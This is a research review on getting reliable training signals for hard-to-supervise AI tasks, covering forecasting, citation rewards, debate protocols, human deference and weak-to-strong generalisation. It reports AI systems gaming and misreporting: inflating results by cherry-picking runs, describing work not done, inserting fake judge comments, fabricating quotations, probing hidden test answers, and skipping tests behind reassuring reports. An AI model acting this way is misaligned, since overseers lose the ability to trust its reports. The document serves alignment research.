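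Answers to questions about past events can also leak. Over 40% of the questions that passed Chandak and colleagues' earlier checks contained the answer in their own text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it had learned to rely on leaked answers. Search results can also reveal answers, since publishers update articles after their listed date. Xu (2026) points out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that resolved questions may also appear in the text that a model first learned from. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids these leaks by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward when they resolve. Forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of this training, but the approach can only use questions that resolve soon.

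Some questions can be answered only if harm occurs. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of whether an advanced AI system would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious damage. Developers can't safely give it that chance. The Brier score is a poor guide here even though it is proper. While nothing goes wrong, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of zero receives none, so the score slightly rewards complacency every month until a disaster happens. Developers could instead reward a model for predicting the results of existing honesty tests, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, such a reward is no better than the tests.

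### Citations as a reward for research ideas

Good scientists can often tell which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has the results, a skill known as research taste. The number of later papers that cite a paper provides a delayed score for this skill.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. On papers from 2025, published after those in the training pairs, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

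A new idea has no citations to base a reward on yet, so Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their citation-trained judge as a reward model. A second model proposed several follow-up ideas to a recent paper, and each idea's reward was how often the judge preferred it to the others. Nobody has tried out the ideas, but a panel of three AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a judge without citation training, so most of the improvement came from training against an AI judge, and the citations added the last 8.5 points.

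Over-optimisation is a risk here, as with any learned judge, and the real citations that would reveal it are years away.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that a judge who compares papers on different problems may just learn which topics are popular. They extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year. Their reward model predicted a paper's class from its goal and idea, and was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They used this model to train an idea generator, and compared the generator's ideas with published ideas for the same goal. The share of its ideas that AI judges rated as impactful rose from 31% to 52%. Training the generator only to imitate published ideas had lowered that share to 27%.

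When the goal is fixed, an idea can't gain from a popular topic, but it can still gain from a fashionable method. Tong and colleagues ran related checks, matching papers by topic in one and by author and institution in another. Their judge kept its advantage in both. They accept that such checks can't remove every bias, and that some important papers attract few citations at first.

Citations contain information that isn't available when a paper is first judged. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains an AI reviewer on them because human reviewers often reject papers that later prove influential. But citations record which work other researchers took up, not whether it was true. When a whole field shares a mistake, as physicists did about the aether, a citation reward trains the model to repeat it.

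### Reaching the results of finished research

Experiments can contradict what a whole field believes, so a reward based on their results is harder to earn by repeating a popular mistake. One way to build such a reward is to take finished research that the model has never seen and score how much of the result the model can reach by itself.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried this as a test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training technique. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human paper, published too late for either model to have learned from it. The models could use any method, because only the size of the improvement counted. After an adjustment for training time, the better model achieved 15% of the paper's gains.

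Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the good ones. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its true average by about 1.5 points. A reward based on the model's own best run would encourage this, so a developer would need to repeat the winning method in fresh runs. The test also became outdated quickly, because newer models had probably seen the paper in training by the time Epoch AI had finished writing it up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by copying part of the paper's method without acknowledging it.

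In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and measured how well these matched the papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The baseline was how well the human papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely took the same concrete approach.

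A proposal that matches no human paper might just be original. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. The experts were still judging in advance, since nobody ran the experiments. Rewarding resemblance to published work would have the same weakness as rewarding citations, because it would reward doing what the field was about to do anyway.

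AI systems do much better at choosing experiments when there is a score to improve. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same result. A separate AI wrote all the code for the models, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The contrast with IdeaTaste may be partly because IdeaTaste tested weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

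Unpublished research offers another way to avoid leaked answers. In a test that R&D World reported, two AI agents each took on the central question of an unpublished conference paper, and the researchers who wrote it graded the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test, in which scientists at US national laboratories contributed follow-up projects from their own work and listed conditions that any good paper on them must meet. None of 135 AI-written papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that didn't match its records. These tests still rely on human graders. But a scientist who has already worked on a question is harder to fool than one who is new to it, and developers could reserve such questions for training as well as testing.

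### A test for every other method

Even if finished research supplies too few cases to train on, researchers could use it to test other methods. Bowkis and colleagues propose it as a source of hard-to-supervise tasks with known answers. For example, researchers could take a model whose training data ends in 2024 and a disputed question that experiments settled in 2025. They would train one copy of the model with rubrics, another with ordinary human approval and a third with some new method, using judges who don't know the result. They would then check which copy came closest to the settled answer. Unlike in sandwiching, even the experts of 2024 didn't know the answer, so the test is much closer to the situation where nobody can judge the work reliably.

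Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a half-finished project and comparing what it does next with what the human team did.

The strongest models have usually been trained on the most recent data, so there is the least finished research that they haven't already seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates, because many more results have come out since those dates. But a method that works on these models may not work on the ones that developers most need to supervise.

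Past research may be unlike the research still needed. An answer key built from it contains only questions that somebody managed to settle, and the remaining questions may be open because no experiment can settle them. Some of the answers will also be wrong. For example, an answer key from psychology in 2010 would have included findings that later failed to replicate.

The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. If a method can't beat ordinary human approval on questions that turned out to have clear answers, there is little reason to trust it on questions that don't have them. If it does well, researchers could check whether its advantage is as large on questions that took ten years to settle as on those that took one. That would be some reason to expect the advantage to extend to questions that take even longer, though a smaller advantage on the ten-year questions would be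 a warning that it may not.

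## Can AI assistance make human judgement good enough to train on?

Finished research can supply answers to grade against for only a small share of hard questions. For many of the others, human judgement may be the only available source of reward. Scalable oversight tries to improve that judgement with help from AI.

### Critics, debates and smaller questions

The simplest helper is a critic, a model that reads an answer and points out its flaws. A person reads the answer and the critique, then gives the answer a score, which is used as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two early studies of such critics. Critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code written by a model (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), but critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models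 were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so it isn't clear whether critics improve as fast as flaws become harder to find.

Developers can train the critic too. But if they reward it whenever the judge rejects an answer, it may learn to persuade the judge to reject good answers, so the model that wrote the answer needs a chance to reply. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a full version of this exchange, called debate. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and one side's reward is the other side's loss. The aim is to train a model whose answers hold up under criticism, and users need not see any debate once it is trained.

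Decomposition splits a question into parts that a person can judge, then combines the verdicts to set the reward for the whole answer. Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification build whole training sequences on this idea, but errors add up. If an argument has ten steps and a person judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently, all ten verdicts are right only about 60% of the time. In a debate, by contrast, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a single step, and the judge decides only that one.

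### From "the model is honest" to a line in a log

Suppose researchers give a model 200 tasks on which a false report would earn it more praise, and it reports truthfully every time. One debater claims this shows the model is honest.

The other debater objects that the model could tell it was being tested, so the experiment shows only how it behaves under observation. The first replies that the tasks were copies of real work, with nothing to mark them as tests. The second points out that the files were in a folder called "honesty_test". The first says that the researchers renamed the folder before the experiment began. The second says that they renamed it only after task 120, and that the log shows the model read the old name during task 57.

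The judge can now open the log and look for the name. This takes a minute and requires no knowledge of how to test a model for honesty. If the name is there, the second debater wins, and training makes the first debater less likely to make such claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a dispute about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a library is installed.

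The judge checks whether the name is in the log, not whether the model is honest. If the name isn't there, the first debater wins, but the judge has learned only that one objection fails. That supports the original claim only if the second debater raised the strongest available objection. A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to do so, but it may have missed a better one.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

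The central argument for debate is that it should be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. A debater who defends a false claim has to support it with further claims, and at least one of those must also be false. The opponent only has to find it and keep asking about it until the judge can check the answer. An honest debater can give a true explanation for each of its claims. If this is right, better debaters should make the judge more accurate, and training should favour honest answers.

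Irving and colleagues proved that, in a version of debate, a judge with little computing power can correctly decide problems far too complex for it to solve alone. Their proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in the other's argument.

Real models can't always find the flaw in an argument. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no publicly known method can find them efficiently. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims about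 the ranges is false, but neither knows which.

The honest debater has to attack one range, and will probably pick one where the claim is true. Suppose the dishonest debater splits its argument into four parts, then splits each part into four twice more, which gives 64 final claims. If only one of them is false and the honest debater has to guess which, the dishonest debater wins about 98% of the time.

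The judge could run the quick test for the prime, but most arguments have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that the problem arose by itself in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into parts. A second model, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part to examine and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. In that last round,

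prover's reward = direction × (verdict − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, and the verdict is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The direction is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high and 0 if it called p about right. The estimator's reward is the same number with the opposite sign.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being true and a 100% chance that exactly one is false, so it can consistently give the main claim no chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and challenges 75% as too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 otherwise, which averages zero. Challenging 75% as too high also averages zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has more information about the flaw than the estimator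 has, so hiding the flaw from both models doesn't help it.

The earlier rounds check that the estimator is consistent. A computer draws truth values for the parts from the estimator's probabilities, works out what they imply for the claim they are meant to prove, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability for that claim. An estimator that calls a claim unlikely but accepts all the parts that prove it loses reward. The prover also earns a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. A good estimator can stop the prover from gaining much in later rounds, so the incentive to answer correctly comes from this first reward.

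#### What the guarantee assumes

The person's judgement in the last round has to be right. An honest prover must also be able to split a true claim into parts that it can answer itself, and the conclusion must not depend too delicately on those parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this last condition stability. A conclusion is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε,

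probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion depends on every step of a 300-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

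The protocol can defeat false arguments without stability, but it needs stability to accept true ones. An honest prover can therefore lose with a correct argument that is unstable. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to a proof checker.

The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong. The bound on how much computation the estimator needs contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which the July 2026 revision fixed by redefining stability.

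The theorem describes the best strategies for the two models but doesn't show that the models will learn them in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a version of the protocol, using questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed. In the paper's sample debate, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The models were too weak to play the game well, so the experiment couldn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

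### Early experiments that hid the text

Most early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success with human debaters in 2023. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could see only the quotations that the debaters chose. Judges did better with a debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped in this setting, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

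*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of task to train debaters against copies of themselves. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reported that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and that debate was the only method they tested for which this improvement was significant.

In these successful experiments, the judge lacked the text, so a debater could help just by quoting the right line. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as maths and code, where the judge could see everything but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate did somewhat better than consultancy, but not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

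Consultancy is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because in most versions the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A model that chooses which answer to argue for is a harder baseline and closer to ordinary use.

### People as judges

In the human part of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged pairs of opposing statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of about 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

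| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the judges who saw a debate started about ten points below those who heard one adviser and finished about nine points above them. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so the final nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Judges who discussed the debate with one another did no better afterwards.

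Single judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, which is a serious problem if their errors all favour the same kind of answer.

These judges could see everything that the debaters wrote but, as in sandwiching, they lacked knowledge that an expert has.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most under the same instruction, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Experiments with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how debate affects people.

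#### Deferring to the model

People can also appear to supervise a model well when they are mostly copying it. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

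That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person catches none of the model's mistakes. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the others, together they get 79% right. On questions where the person knows nothing, they do exactly as well as the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a pilot with 192 people and harder questions. The model, an early GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73%, so neither group was more accurate than the model it was supposed to supervise.

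In the main experiment, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A list of research questions written by the model gave no overall advantage. The researchers tested only simple kinds of help, not a debate with several turns, but their result suggests that a judge's confidence is not good evidence that assistance has worked.

### When the judge lacks skill

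Elasky and colleagues studied weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The judges could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A critic first said whether it agreed with the answer, and then the two models argued. The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

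Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with having a model just defend its own answer. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Most of the benefit came from the judges approving fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 points.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just noting them. Neither was true of the two pairs that failed. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, added maths problems and described the condition instead as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

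Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the models aren't being trained to win.

### Training models by debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate still helps when a model trains against the judge. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and to criticise solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the rest, so six votes out of eight for the solver earned it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

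With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With the critic it peaked at 74.7%, and with a verifier it reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the verifier. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

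Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. With a critic, it didn't learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally said that a problem was flawed.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge, who was swayed by length. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but such a short limit also makes subtle errors hard to explain. Even with the limit, critics learned to complain about ambiguous wording and, when the judge was weaker, to make up quotations and attribute them to the solution.

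Another experiment counts against the idea that truth has a natural advantage. The researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned this slowly, even though the model learned to classify solutions accurately itself in a separate test. So the main difficulty was convincing the judge of a mistake, rather than spotting it.

A reply from the solver made no difference with the ordinary judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored them one at a time, although comparison had worked well for short stories.

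Other training experiments have found broadly similar results. Kenton and colleagues describe one by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate made an open model more accurate at maths, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that needs less computation. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver and critic each picked the ones the judge rated highest. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most effective critiques had no clear further benefit.

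Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't learn worked no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that picking the best of a few dozen solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of training steps do. Over that many steps, a solver has time to learn the weaknesses of a fixed critic, just as it learns those of a fixed judge.

In each of these training experiments, the judge was an AI model and the tasks had known answers. Mathematical errors are also unusually easy to point out. An AI judge may be much worse at telling sound objections from merely persuasive ones when the question is about policy or research.

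### When the last question still needs judgement

A log settled the debate about the honest model because the second debater had objected to a folder name. A better objection would have been that all 200 tasks were trivial and the model might lie when more is at stake. The debaters could then agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about how much behaviour on trivial tasks reveals about behaviour on important ones, and no document would settle that disagreement.

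Bowkis and colleagues make this objection to scalable oversight in general. Most protocols assume that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part of a task. When a task is hard to supervise, some parts will be hard to judge too, and experts will disagree about them. Combining verdicts that share the same uncertainty is a separate difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true of AI alignment research.

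Splitting a question into slightly easier parts may not make human judgement more reliable. Suppose a person judges a question correctly 60% of the time, and judges each of its three parts correctly 80% of the time, independently. If one wrong verdict spoils the result, the person reaches the right answer through the parts only 51% of the time. They would need to judge each part correctly about 84% of the time just to match the original 60%.

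The judge of a debate rules on only one part of the argument, and the debaters choose which part. If people are reliably wrong about one question in twenty, a dishonest debater can learn to steer every argument towards those questions, so an average accuracy of 95% would offer little protection. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which shows that judges' systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and suggests that a more varied jury might reduce the risk. A varied jury helps only if some jurors don't make the same error.

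Two brilliant debaters arguing in 1880 about whether light needs the aether might have narrowed their dispute to the simple question of whether a wave can travel through space with nothing to carry it. Almost any physicist of the time would have said no, since sound needs air and ocean waves need water. The debate would have worked as designed and rewarded the wrong answer. Prover-estimator debate would have had the same problem, because its guarantee relies on the final verdict.

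The honest debater needed an experiment. A debate can usefully help people notice that a disagreement depends on an experiment nobody has run, but the judge would have to be allowed to withhold the reward until someone had run it.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

Developers can try to work out what caused a mistaken verdict and reinterpret the feedback, instead of preventing the mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believed about an AI system's behaviour when they judged it.

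Suppose a reviewer approves an AI agent's work because its report implies that it ran all the tests, when it actually skipped half of them. Ordinary training uses her approval to reward what the agent did, which teaches it to skip tests and write reassuring reports. If developers know what she believed, they can infer from her approval that she values work with all the tests run, and reward that instead.

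The correction depends on knowing what the reviewer believed. Developers can't tell from her approval alone whether she was unaware of the skipped tests or knew about them and didn't mind. They could ask her, or infer her beliefs from what she had read, but a wrong guess would add a new error to the reward.

They also need to know what really happened. They can check the agent's records for the skipped tests, but they would have shared the evaluators' mistaken belief in the aether and seen nothing to correct.

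## Does training on tasks people can check carry over to tasks they cannot?

Developers can't correct a mistaken verdict unless they know it was mistaken. They could instead accept that they can't judge some tasks, train the model on the data they can supply, and hope that the skill carries over to those tasks. That data has one of two defects.

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the training labels are all correct but cover only easy cases. A developer might train a model to forecast what pension reforms do in their first year, then ask it for ten-year forecasts. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the training labels cover the hard cases, but some of the labels are wrong. The developer might train the model on economists' judgments of ten-year forecasts, hoping that it learns what the economists were trying to judge without learning their mistakes.

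### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers disagree about how well easy-to-hard generalisation works. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and Nayak's team got much less encouraging results in their own experiments.

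They collected the answers of thousands of models to six standard tests and rated each question's difficulty with a formula that exam designers use:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. RLHF uses the same curve to turn a difference in reward into a probability of preference.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each test's questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved mainly on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On a broad test of academic subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. When the training and test groups differed greatly in difficulty, some models did worse than they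 had without fine-tuning.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues taught models to imitate correct answers, while *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on 802 simpler examples of multi-step procedures. Every method except plain imitation improved performance on harder examples, and reinforcement learning with GRPO helped most, though accuracy still fell as complexity rose. Kordi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that reward models trained on easy problems can carry over to harder ones even where models trained to solve easy problems do not. This would be useful if it holds more widely, because hard-to-supervise tasks lack a reliable judge.

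Another likely explanation is that people and models find different things difficult. Hase and colleagues used human ratings among other measures of difficulty, and Kordi and colleagues found that such ratings mostly have little relation to what models get wrong. Difficulty for people matters more for supervision, because people can label only what they can judge. Training on the cases people can judge might be enough where people struggle and models don't, but a ten-year policy forecast is probably difficult for both.

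Burns and colleagues tested models on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. Models trained only on easy puzzles became more accurate on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training.

### From a weak teacher's labels to a stronger model

Burns and colleagues' main experiments, at OpenAI in 2023, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Each experiment had three steps:

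1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best result it could have reached.

The PGR scale runs from the teacher's score to the result of step 3. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and initial training took millions of times more computation for the largest than for the smallest.

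The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better varied greatly. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest teachers and above 0.4 when teacher and student were similar in size. For predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, it was only about 0.1. Reward models in RLHF make this kind of prediction, so the method worked worst on the task most relevant to training on human judgement.

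A student model can beat its teacher because it already learned a lot about the task in its initial training. The teacher's labels mainly need to show which part of that knowledge the student should report. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' errors, but larger students copied fewer.

They reduced this copying by giving weight to the student's own opinion. In the usual form of training, the target for each example is the teacher's label. In the new form, it is

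target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own yes-or-no answer

Suppose the teacher gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, the student classifies it as wrong, and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student towards its own classification. The researchers raised α gradually from zero, so that the student learned from the teacher at first. Training this way raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

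Like other rewards based on a model's agreement with itself, the method strengthens the student's confident mistakes. It also used outside information. The researchers had balanced the data so that about half the answers were correct, and they set the student's threshold for "yes" so that exactly half of each batch passed.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. First, their student models had never learned to imitate small models, whereas a model trained on human writing is very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Second, the initial training data probably contained questions much like the test questions, with good answers written by people, and there may be no such text about problems that nobody has solved.

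### Nine AI agents and a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion.

The study had three tasks, each with two possible answers: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. For each task, the researchers held back test questions, some from the same source as the training data and some from elsewhere. For example, the maths test included problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the code test used harder problems than the training set.

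Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the task for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start. They shared findings on a forum, and a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

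Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without different starting points soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

#### How one of the methods works

One method, which reached 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong:

1. Before training, ask the student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Record how strongly it leans each way.
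2. For each pair, note how confident the teacher was, how strongly and consistently the student leaned, and whether they agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher errs on pairs of that type. The estimate is the one that makes the teacher's labels most probable, given the student's opinions.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's opinion to get a probability that each reply is better.
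5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new opinions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeat the process once more.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from each source. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher prefers reply B. If the teacher is right on 80% of such pairs, the odds for A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58, a probability of 37%, so the result is B. If the teacher is right on only 55% of such pairs, the odds for A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.45/0.55) = 1.91, a probability of 66%, so the result is A.

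The method works without correct labels, but only if the student's judgments contain information that the teacher lacks. If the student and the teacher make the same mistake, they agree, and the method cannot detect it.

#### Starting with the labels the teacher is sure of

A simpler method reached 0.68 by training the student in two phases. The student first makes two passes over the half of the data where the teacher is most confident. It then makes three passes over all the data, with smaller updates so that the doubtful labels don't erase what it learned from the confident ones.

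Training first on confident labels works if those labels are more often right. Burns and colleagues found that their small teacher models' confidence was usually a good guide to accuracy. But people are confidently wrong on hard-to-supervise tasks, so the first phase could teach the model their worst errors, and the second would be too gentle to correct them.

#### Other tasks and a production model

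The researchers tried two of the methods on maths and code, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, compared with roughly 0.2 for most of the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies are more helpful. The method estimates the teacher's errors. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, although its PGR in the study was well below the best. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those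 preferences in too simple a way, since the model had to answer with just "A" or "B". They tested only this method, so the result doesn't show that the others would fail too.

#### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it used that answer and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained from many random starting points and kept the run that scored highest. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

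None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught cheating. They used maths and code tasks only to check methods that the agents had developed on chat tasks, where cheating was harder.

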